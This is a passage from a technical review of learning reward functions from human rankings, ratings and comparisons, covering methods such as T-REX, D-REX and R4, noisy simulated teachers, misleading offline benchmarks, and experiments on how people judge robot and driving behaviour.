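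| Game | Accuracy of labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, workers' labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |

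With the workers' labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, compared with seven under the true ranking. (Brown and colleagues give the lowest accuracy as 63% in their main text, but their appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro.)

Label accuracy alone does not explain why the method worked in some games and not others. The Beam Rider labels were poor, but in that game even a reward for survival beats T-REX. In Enduro, where survival earns nothing, labels only slightly better than chance led to complete failure. The clearest success is Breakout, where accurate labels produced a score far above that of a survival reward. In Seaquest, the score was only slightly higher than the best demonstration's, and the researchers again reported the best of three policies.

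Brown and colleagues expected these labels to be less accurate than a demonstrator's own, since the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random. The accuracy after voting also overstates how reliable a single worker is. If all workers were equally reliable on every pair and judged independently, each would need to be right only about 60% of the time to reach 76% accuracy after voting, as in Q\*bert. A single teacher who was right that often would provide much worse labels. Voting also requires many judgements, since six answers for each of 66 pairs make 396 per game.

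The researchers measured the effect of errors more directly on Hopper, the one-legged robot. They ranked its nine worst demonstrations in the true order, then randomly swapped neighbours. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs, or five out of 36, were in the wrong order. The workers' error rate was above 15% in every Atari game except Breakout, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in four of those games, so this threshold is not general.

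The Hopper test is also less demanding than it looks. Randomly swapping neighbours mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality, and it creates no pattern that the network could learn. A person's errors may follow a pattern, though. For example, if the teacher of the docking robot consistently overrates runs that start fast, the network may learn to reward fast starts, even if fewer than 15% of the pairs are wrong.

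### Rankings from time order

A learning agent usually improves, so its later attempts can be ranked above its earlier ones without anyone judging them. Brown and colleagues tested this by ranking the robot demonstrations in the order the training algorithm had produced them. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings, as it had with the true ranking. The distance travelled was higher than with the true ranking in four settings and lower in the other four, including Hopper's last stage, where it fell from 15.8 to 11.2.

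This removes the need for labels but still depends on the true reward, because the agent improved by training on that reward. The researchers also used true returns to decide which demonstrations belonged to each stage. A developer could instead record a person practising. If the teacher steers the docking robot a little better each time, the recordings are already in ranked order. But the network may then reward anything else that changes during practice, such as the daylight in the room.

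### Rankings from added noise

D-REX, short for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, creates both the graded behaviour and the ranking from demonstrations that nobody has ranked. Brown and colleagues designed it for cases where ranking is tedious or the demonstrations are too similar to rank. It works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy by supervised learning.
2. Choose several noise levels between 0 and 1. At level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
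3. Run the clone several times at each level.
4. Rank every trajectory above those made with more noise, and treat trajectories from the same level as equal.
5. Apply T-REX to this ranking, then train a policy on the learned reward.

On Atari, the researchers did 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%, which gave them 4,000 ranked pairs from only ten demonstrations. The method assigns low reward to features that become more common as noise increases and high reward to those that become less common.

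The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random policy and that performance falls as noise increases. Brown and colleagues tested the second assumption in two robot tasks and seven Atari games. Average performance fell almost steadily from the demonstrator's level to that of a random policy. Pan and colleagues object that the assumption may not hold in more complex domains. It could fail even in the docking room. If the cloned robot got stuck against a table leg, an occasional random move would free it and improve its performance.

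A noise-based ranking also contains less information than a teacher's. Suppose every docking demonstration goes around the table. With little noise, the clone follows the detour and reaches the dock, and with more noise it wanders off. The detour tiles appear more often in the higher-ranked trajectories, so D-REX is likely to reward the detour as well as the dock. A teacher could correct this by ranking a short route above a long one, but noise levels only show how the demonstrator differs from random behaviour.

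Even so, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In HalfCheetah, it raised the return from 188 to 973 using a single demonstration. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. It also beat an agent rewarded for survival in every Atari game except Pong, six of the seven. The results still depended on a true reward, because the demonstrator was an agent partly trained on it, and the researchers reported whichever of three policies had the highest true score.

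### Ratings from people

A teacher can also rate trajectories one at a time. Kharyal and colleagues developed R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL) for such ratings. In each training step, R4 takes one trajectory from every rating class, predicts their returns and ranks them. It then minimises

loss = (1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

where n is the number of classes. Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, while the learned reward gives them ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so R4 uses a smooth approximation that shows the network how to change its predictions.

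A set of ratings implies many comparisons. For example, 100 ratings spread evenly over five classes give 4,000 pairs in which one trajectory is rated above the other. The teacher can also mark two trajectories as equally bad, whereas a comparison can only record a tie.

Eight people took part in the human study. Each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks, moving a robot arm to a target and making Hopper run. They chose how many rating classes to use, and used between 4 and 12. Some classes contained only one trajectory, and participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. Even so, policies trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher returns in both tasks than policies trained with an earlier rating-based method. They did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings.

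This is good evidence that R4 works better with real people's ratings than its predecessor does. But the human study did not include pairwise comparisons, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with those. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but there is no workload rating for pairwise comparisons to set beside it. The study also relied on the true reward, both to train the agent that produced the recordings and to score the final policies. R4's theoretical guarantee assumes that people sort trajectories into classes without error, and these participants made errors if they were trying to rate by the true reward.

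### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

If researchers must use a program as the teacher, they can at least make it imperfect. Lee and colleagues start from a perfect teacher that always prefers the higher true return, and then change one thing at a time:

| Teacher | How it differs from the perfect one |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so close pairs are nearly a coin toss |
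| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if both segments have low returns |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

The myopic teacher gives each step 90% as much weight as the next one, so the tenth step before the last gets about a third of the last step's weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking and two object-handling tasks, with ten runs each. One was a version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. The other, PEBBLE, first explores without any labels so that the early questions show more varied behaviour. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On the difficult task of making a four-legged robot walk, the skipping and equal teachers helped more than the perfect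 one. This may be because a perfect teacher must pick a winner however small the difference.

The weakness is worrying because a 10% error rate is lower than the Atari workers' rate in every game, even after voting. But the scripted errors are simple changes to a known reward, and a person may make several kinds of error at once or want something else. Lee and colleagues also tuned the algorithms separately for each task, which a developer without a true reward cannot do in the same way.

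Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that all users want the same thing. Each simulated user weighs three qualities, such as stable posture and saving energy, and labels segments as good or bad. The researchers then changed 16% or 28% of the labels by introducing errors like those in B-Pref. Their method, PREC, groups users with similar preferences and learns one reward per group. When each user gave only 50 or 100 labels, PREC generally satisfied users better than one reward for everyone or a separate reward for each person. However, the simulated users' preferences still follow formulas that the researchers wrote, and they leave real preferences to future work.

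### Benchmarks on which a wrong reward works

Evaluating a method by the true reward can also mislead, because policies trained on recorded data can do well even with an uninformative reward, as Shin and colleagues found. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three training runs.

| Task and source of the recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
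| HalfCheetah, partly trained agent | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert agent | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Medium maze, trips to random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |

When the reward is zero everywhere, the training algorithm in these runs becomes behavioural cloning, so it does well whenever the recordings show good behaviour. Li (2023) reports in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even the negative of the true reward can produce good policies on many benchmarks. Algorithms that learn from fixed data are pessimistic about anything outside it, which pushes the policy to stay close to recorded behaviour. If every recording shows the robot docking, a policy that stays close to the recordings will dock even if its reward penalises docking.

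This makes some impressive results uninformative. Shin and colleagues scale scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. On the first HalfCheetah dataset, rewards learned from comparisons scored between 94 and 103, depending on the method for choosing questions, but the constant reward in the table scored 97. In the medium maze, the constant reward did worse than a random policy and the learned rewards scored between 44 and 86, so this task can be used to compare methods.

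Shin and colleagues therefore kept only tasks on which uninformative rewards lost at least about 20% of the possible performance. A task can pass this test and still be a poor benchmark. The HalfCheetah dataset of random actions barely reached the threshold, and even the true reward produced a return of 11 on it, compared with 4,096 on the better recordings.

### Checking a learned reward

Without a true reward, a developer can first test the learned reward on comparisons left out of training, measuring how often it gives a higher return to the trajectory the teacher preferred. The test set needs to be fairly large, because 40 correct predictions out of 50 are consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Asking the teacher some questions twice is also useful, because if their answers often change, no reward could predict them perfectly.

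Rankings allow a similar test. Kharyal and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how similarly two rewards order a set of trajectories. Without a true reward, a developer could compare the learned reward's ordering with a person's ranking.

Inspecting individual predictions can reveal what the network has learned. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues found the game screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, then covered small patches of each to see which parts affected the prediction. In Breakout, the screen with the highest predicted reward had many bricks destroyed, and the one with the lowest had all its bricks intact. Inspection can expose a bad reward, but it cannot confirm that a reward is good. In Hero, the lowest-rated screen sensibly showed the player dying in an explosion, but the trained policy still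 scored nothing.

A developer should also train policies on a constant reward, a zero reward and, for tasks that can end early, a reward for survival. If people can't distinguish these policies from the one trained on the learned reward, the teacher's labels probably added little.

For some tasks, a program can count how often the desired behaviour occurs even though nobody has written a full reward for it. Shin and colleagues did this for a cart with a swinging pole, using recordings of random actions. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the recordings and 111 under the trained policy. When the goal was to spin the pole anticlockwise, the count rose from 72 to 190.

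People can also compare the finished policy with the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues used the true score to choose between short segments and whole trajectories in Enduro, and to pick the best of three training runs. Without that score, a developer would have to make such choices by watching the policies. The final comparison should then use new episodes, and the people judging it should not know which policy produced which video.

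## Do people compare behaviours the way the methods assume?

A simulated teacher follows the choice model its programmer gave it, but a person may not. Methods that learn from live comparisons or ranked demonstrations usually make three assumptions about the teacher. First, the teacher values behaviour in a stable way, and the value of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Second, the teacher makes fewer errors as the difference in value grows, following the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Third, the teacher's answer depends only on the two behaviours, not on the wording of the question or the teacher's opinion of the robot.

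The second assumption matters because a teacher who makes errors at a constant rate also gets easy pairs wrong, and no reward can explain those answers. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) simulated such a teacher for a robot arm learning to press a button. An existing comparison-based method succeeded in 16% of attempts when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, and in 2% when the teacher reversed 15%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time. Experiments with people bear more directly on the other two assumptions.

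### Three accounts of a choice between segments

Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, assumed that people compare the reward collected within each segment. This is the partial return:

partial return = Σ rₜ

It ignores where the behaviour is heading. A car that is about to hit a wall has not yet lost any reward, so its partial return can be higher than that of a car that has just escaped with a scrape. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions are. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s onwards, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in that state and acting optimally afterwards. Then

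segment regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

An optimal action adds nothing to the sum, and a mistake adds the return it is expected to cost. (Segment regret is not the cumulative regret that dueling posterior sampling tries to limit.) A third account looks at how much better or worse off the agent is at the end of the segment:

change in expected return = Σ rₜ + V\*(end state) − V\*(start state)

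Each account puts its own quantity into the same logistic formula, with lower regret preferred.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, illustrates the difference with a driving game. A van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the goal is six moves away, so the best possible return is 50 − 6 = 44. In one segment, the van makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a partial return of −3, and could still earn 47. In the other, it makes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin, which it can collect only once, for a partial return of −2, and could still earn 41.

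The coin segment's partial return is one point higher than the direct segment's, so the partial-return model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. But the coin segment has a regret of 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5 and the direct segment has a regret of 0, so under segment regret or change in expected return, the direct segment has a 99% chance of being preferred.

These two accounts always agree when the dynamics involve no chance, but they can differ when chance is involved. Suppose the van is three moves from the goal and enters a tunnel. It is equally likely to come out one move from the goal or on a sheep, in which case it loses 50 points and the episode ends. Entering the tunnel has an expected return of −1.5, compared with 47 for driving on, so its regret is 48.5 even if the van comes out near the goal.

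| Segment | Partial return | Segment regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the goal | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three moves away, with a coin | −2 | 5 | −5 |
| One ordinary move towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| One move into the tunnel, with a lucky exit | −1 | 48.5 | +1 |

A teacher who judges outcomes would prefer the lucky tunnel to the ordinary move, while one who judges decisions would strongly prefer the ordinary move. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

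### Why the accounts agree on complete episodes

The difference matters less when the teacher compares whole trajectories. Without chance, Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is simply the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. Substituting this into the formula for regret gives

segment regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − rₜ − V\*(sₜ₊₁)] = V\*(start state) − Σ rₜ − V\*(end state)

because the value of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After a complete episode there is no more reward to collect, so the value of the end state is zero and

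segment regret = V\*(start state) − return

Two episodes with the same start share the first term, so the one with lower regret has the higher return, and the gap in regret equals the gap in return. The predicted probabilities are therefore the same whether people compare regret or return. In the docking task, the best possible return is 6 and the three demonstrations had returns of 4, 3 and 1. Their regrets are 2, 3 and 5, which gives the same ranking with the same gaps.

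Regret and return can rank two episodes differently if the episodes start in different places. A robot that starts one step from the dock but takes three steps to reach it earns 7, with a regret of 2, while one that starts four steps away and drives perfectly earns only 6, with a regret of 0. Chance can also make the two measures disagree, because a good decision can turn out badly. Change in expected return requires fewer conditions to agree with return. It gives the same ranking for any two complete episodes with the same start, even when chance plays a part.

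In dueling posterior sampling, the teacher compares only whole trajectories, which avoids the problem of unfinished segments. However, its theory allows random dynamics, and its Mountain Car episodes started in random states. A teacher who judged the quality of the decisions could therefore prefer the trajectory with the lower return, and the method would treat that preference as noise.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this agreement between accounts. Its researchers simulated all their labels. They considered partial return a poor model of how people judge segments, but regret took too much computation to use in their tasks. They therefore compared whole trajectories that shared the same start and end states. This made credit assignment harder. In one task, giving insulin to a simulated patient, a single answer covered 5,760 steps. They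 also point out that nobody knows whether people judge whole trajectories by regret. A real teacher may follow neither model, even though the derivation shows that the two agree.

### Cutting demonstrations brings the difference back

For T-REX, Brown and colleagues also started from a ranking of whole demonstrations but trained the network on the partial returns of segments cut from those demonstrations. Sestini and colleagues still train their reward this way.

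The driving game shows what can go wrong. Suppose one complete demonstration goes straight to the goal in six moves and earns 44, while another fetches the coin first, takes twelve moves and earns 39. The direct demonstration ranks higher under all three accounts. Three-move segments from the two demonstrations can be paired in 40 ways, and T-REX always labels the segment from the direct demonstration as better. The table shows how often that label agrees with each measure.

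| Pairs and measure | Label right | Tie | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 pairs, by partial return | 9 | 19 | 12 |
| All 40 pairs, by segment regret | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| 10 pairs allowed by the start-time rule, by partial return | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 pairs allowed by the start-time rule, by segment regret | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Many labels are wrong when judged by partial return, although the teacher made no mistake. For most Atari games, T-REX requires that the segment from the better demonstration start no earlier than the other segment, and this rule increases the proportion of wrong labels here. No labels are wrong when judged by regret in this example, because the direct demonstration is perfect throughout. If it contained a mistake, a segment with that mistake could have more regret than a good segment from the worse demonstration.

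A network trained on these labels may therefore learn which states or moves show progress, instead of the true reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a closely related mistake, in which people answer according to regret but the learner assumes they are comparing partial return. The learned reward then approximates the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), maximising this reward still produces an equivalent optimal policy. This makes sense because optimal actions score zero and all others score less. But an advantage describes good moves in one environment. If the goal moves to the other side of the map, a reward for driving east becomes harmful, while 50 points for reaching the goal is still correct.

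### What unlimited labels could reveal

Knox and colleagues also compared the accounts in theory, by asking what a learner could infer from unlimited labels. If the labels follow regret and the learner assumes this, any reward that best fits the labels has the same optimal policies as the true reward, which is not guaranteed if the labels follow partial return.

One reason is that comparing segments of equal length doesn't determine the reward's zero point. In the driving game, adding 2 to every reward wouldn't change any predicted preference, but it would make it best to avoid the goal and drive around forever. Regret would change, because different moves would be optimal.

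Comparisons based on partial return can also fail to show which action is better when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. A teacher who judges by partial return and never makes errors ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the win is 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell which action is better. A teacher who judges by regret prefers the safe action when the win is 9 and the risky action when it is 11, whether the risky action wins or loses. The problem with partial return is smaller if the teacher sometimes makes errors, because their frequency shows how large the differences in return are.

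### What people's choices fit

These results would have little practical value if people judged segments by partial return. To test whether they do, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them practise a similar driving game on a ten-by-ten grid, with the rewards described as dollar amounts. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

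| Account | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Segment regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable because people could also say that two segments were equally good.

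A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant. People still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they were using information that partial return leaves out. The game involved no chance, so the study can't show whether people were judging the decisions or the change in expected return.

The choice of account also affected the policies. Both accounts always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more human preferences, but regret did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which performed worse than a random policy without that data.

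This is good evidence that partial return doesn't completely describe how people judge short segments. It applies most directly to methods that ask about clips, such as Christiano and colleagues' method. It applies less to people who rank whole demonstrations, and it comes from one simple game whose rewards the researchers had taught the participants.

Regret also makes a strong assumption, that the teacher can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately made optimal driving hard to recognise, but regret still fitted people's comparisons better than partial return did. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model that falls between the two and requires the teacher to know less about the environment than regret does.

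### Can people learn to answer as a method expects?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model instead of changing the model to fit people. They taught everyone the game's rewards and tried to change only how people chose between segments, not what they wanted. In their first experiment, they showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 people its regret, while 42 others saw neither. They didn't tell people to use the numbers, but the answers clearly shifted towards the quantity people were shown. Rewards learned from these answers also led to near-optimal driving more often. The method isn't practical, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward, but it shows that presentation can affect people's answers.

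In the next experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the quantities and then removed the numbers. Both kinds of training worked in the game used for training. But when the learner assumed partial return, the answers from the group trained on partial return led to worse policies than the untrained group's. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return model not fully determining the reward. A teacher can therefore answer as the method assumes and still provide less useful data.

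Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested whether the training carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. People trained on partial return continued to use it, but people trained on regret were no closer to the regret model than an untrained group. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and this group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already followed regret fairly closely. Even so, the learned rewards improved after both kinds of training.

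The easiest change was to reword the question, with nine or ten people per group.

| Question | Intended account | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small, statistically significant shift towards it |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift, with or without chance in the game |
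| "Which path do you prefer to start with?", in a game with tunnels | Change in expected return | No significant shift towards it, but a significant one towards regret |

The last result shows that people may not understand a question as its designer intended. The evidence in these smaller experiments is weaker than the p-values suggest. The tests compared individual answers, but each person gave about 50 of them, and answers from the same person are likely to be similar.

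These findings matter for both approaches, because a person ranking demonstrations also has to interpret what "better" means. A teacher could rank the clumsy docking runs by time spent on the dock or by how sensibly the robot moved. The two rankings usually agree for complete runs from the same start, but they can differ if the robot sometimes slips. Training people to calculate regret mainly helps with comparisons of short segments, where the accounts differ more.

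### Beliefs about the learner

To judge an unfinished segment, a teacher has to imagine what happens next. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people do this, and that expecting a bad continuation can reverse their preference. Both regret and change in expected return assume that the teacher imagines optimal behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that teachers instead imagine what this particular agent would do. Its model replaces V\* and Q\* with the values the teacher expects the agent to achieve.

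Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. If the teacher overestimates how well the car drives and prefers the cliff road, the trained policy may drive the car off the edge.

The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect real choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving. After exclusions and balancing, each group had 46 people.

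People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash has the stronger preference for caution about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

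The study shows that something other than the two clips can influence the answer. It gives weaker evidence that beliefs about the car were the cause, since watching a crash could make people more cautious about driving in general. The researchers also found that people who had seen the crash wrote more negatively about the car's skills, which supports their explanation. But they analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers met that standard.

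Dandekar and colleagues also measured how wrong beliefs about an agent's control affected its average return in a simulated grid with cliffs. Accurate beliefs usually led to higher returns. When the agent took a random action half of the time, labels based on the correct noise level led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels based on the assumption of perfect control. But when only 10% of the agent's actions were random, assuming perfect control gave the better result, 3.1 against 1.5.

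Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing teachers representative examples of the agent's current behaviour throughout training. This suits live comparisons, in which the teacher already sees the learner's attempts. However, the teacher's standards may then change as the learner improves, so that early and late answers no longer fit a single reward. With ranked demonstrations, the teacher finishes ranking before the new policy exists. The teacher sees each demonstration in full and doesn't have to imagine how it ends, but may still rank a flawless drive along the cliff first without knowing whether the learner can repeat it.

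### When the higher score looks worse

Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare segments of a simulated robot arm learning to open a window. The volunteers answered 400 questions during training, each showing two animated segments side by side with their true returns above them to help with difficult pairs. Even so, in the kind of comparison the researchers illustrate, most volunteers chose the segment with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain that a segment can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often volunteers chose the lower-return segment across all 400 questions.

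These choices fit more than one explanation. An indirect movement wastes time, so it may have a high regret even if its partial return is also high. The volunteers may also have disliked clumsiness itself, which the benchmark's reward, based on the positions of the robot's hand and the window, does not measure. If so, no account based on that reward would explain their answers. The displayed returns also seem to have influenced the volunteers less than the numbers in the driving game influenced its participants, perhaps because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught those participants that the score was the goal.

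The volunteers' choices bear directly on live comparisons of segments, but they also complicate how researchers measure accuracy in both approaches. When crowd workers ranked Atari demonstrations, Brown and colleagues counted every disagreement with the game's score as an error. Some workers may have seen correctly what happened in the game but valued something other than the score in how the player performed. A reward that accurately captured their preferences would then look worse when judged by the score.

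## What must the teacher be able to do under each approach?

If the docking robot's owner teaches it by answering questions, the owner has to stay available while the robot trains, compare attempts that may all be clumsy or nearly equal, and apply the same standard throughout. The owner also has to wait between rounds while the learner computes. With T-REX, the owner has to record or find a dozen runs of clearly different quality and rank them consistently, but can then leave.

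### Answering questions during training

Teachers can spend much of a session waiting. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues had ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work teach a simulated hopping robot. After each three-minute round of comparisons, the participants waited about two minutes while the models retrained. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), 15 people taught a real robot arm. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting, and several participants complained.

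Teachers also find it hard to keep one standard. In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people each compared 115 pairs of short videos of a robot arm moving a can, ten of them repeats. People who used an ordinary side-by-side display gave the same answer to 79% of the repeats. If there were only two possible answers and every pair were equally hard, this would mean an error rate of about 12% per answer, since 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79. The algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly with a 10% error rate, although people probably change their minds mostly on close pairs, where a mistake matters less. Agreement may fall further over longer periods. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases.

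Interviews for *FARPLS* suggest several causes of inconsistent answers. Some people were bored, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". Others couldn't decide how much a short path should count because they didn't know how long the paths usually were. One person missed a light collision between the can and the table. People were still fairly confident in their answers, so a teacher's confidence is a poor test of consistency.

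Fatigue can also affect one part of a session more than another. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One of them improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked this person to illustrate drift, so the pattern may be unusual. A similar decline would be a problem in live teaching, because the learner's best attempts usually come late, when the teacher is most tired.

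The system in *FARPLS* repeats a pair about every ten questions and suggests a break if the answer changes. It shows very different pairs first, so that people see the range before they judge close cases, and it provides measurements and links to key moments in the videos. People who used it gave the same answer to repeated pairs 89% of the time but took 39% longer. The system also chose which pairs they saw, so some of the improvement may have come from easier repeats.

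Some pairs are too close for anyone to judge reliably. In *DAPPER* (2025), people called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, and always right when the behaviours differed clearly. Dueling posterior sampling produces more of these close pairs as its two policies converge.

A learner can allow for close pairs by accepting "About Equal" as an answer. The 2020 robot-arm paper extends the Bradley–Terry model with a number δ, the smallest difference that the teacher notices:

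P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)

If δ is 1 and the returns are equal, the teacher answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks A and B 27% of the time each. If A's return is 3 higher than B's, the teacher picks A 88% of the time, "About Equal" 10% and B 2%. In simulations, offering "About Equal" consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

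A teacher who switches criteria can give intransitive answers. For example, the teacher might prefer docking run A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is smoother, and C to A because it stays further from the table. No reward can satisfy all three answers. The Bradley–Terry model fits them best by giving the runs equal returns, so the learner's loss is the same as under the all-zero reward.

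### Supplying and ordering demonstrations

Many of the people who taught the robot arm struggled to steer it with a keyboard. T-REX tolerates bad demonstrations, but some have to be clearly worse than others. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If the comparisons show only that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still so that it doesn't fall. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still. They were describing live comparisons, but a fixed set that contains only falling and standing leaves out the same information.

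A narrow range also makes the ranking less accurate. Suppose 12 recordings fall into three groups of four, and the teacher can't tell the recordings within a group apart. If the teacher orders each group at random, 9 of the 66 pairs (14%) will be wrong on average. With two groups of six, the average rises to 15 pairs (23%), well above the roughly 15% that T-REX could handle on the Hopper robot. The teacher can avoid these errors by giving indistinguishable recordings the same rank, so that T-REX skips those pairs.

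Ranking usually takes fewer judgements than answering live questions. A person can sort 12 recordings with about 30 well-chosen comparisons, and can go back and revise the order. At the pace of the *FARPLS* participants, about 12 seconds per pair, this takes six minutes. According to Kompatscher and colleagues, teaching a simulated robot to walk requires over 700 live comparisons, which would take more than two hours at the same pace. The difference is smaller if the recordings are long, because they take longer to compare than the *FARPLS* videos, which lasted at most eight seconds.

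However, a finished ranking can hide inconsistency in the teacher's judgements. A list has only one order, so it can't contain a cycle even if the judgements did, and the learner can't detect the problem. Rating each recording separately avoids sorting, but the teacher must use the scale consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one person gave the same chatbot response scores of 87 and 54 on different occasions.

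A teacher who leaves before learning starts also can't see what the robot still needs. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, a preliminary review of 20 papers on robot teaching, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) found from four studies that people tended to give redundant or overly safe demonstrations when they gave them all before the robot learned anything. Such demonstrations may also be too similar to rank. In one of the four studies, people cared more about giving varied examples when the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. Letting the teacher see the learning progress, for instance through questions, may help more, but Dallas and colleagues note that it often takes more effort from the teacher.

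### When the demonstrations neglect something important

A person steering a robot arm with a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to its distance from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own level of attention. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total amount of feature i in the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention the teacher gives it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. A teacher who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) therefore produces the same demonstrations as one who cares about it but gives it no attention (βᵢ = 0).

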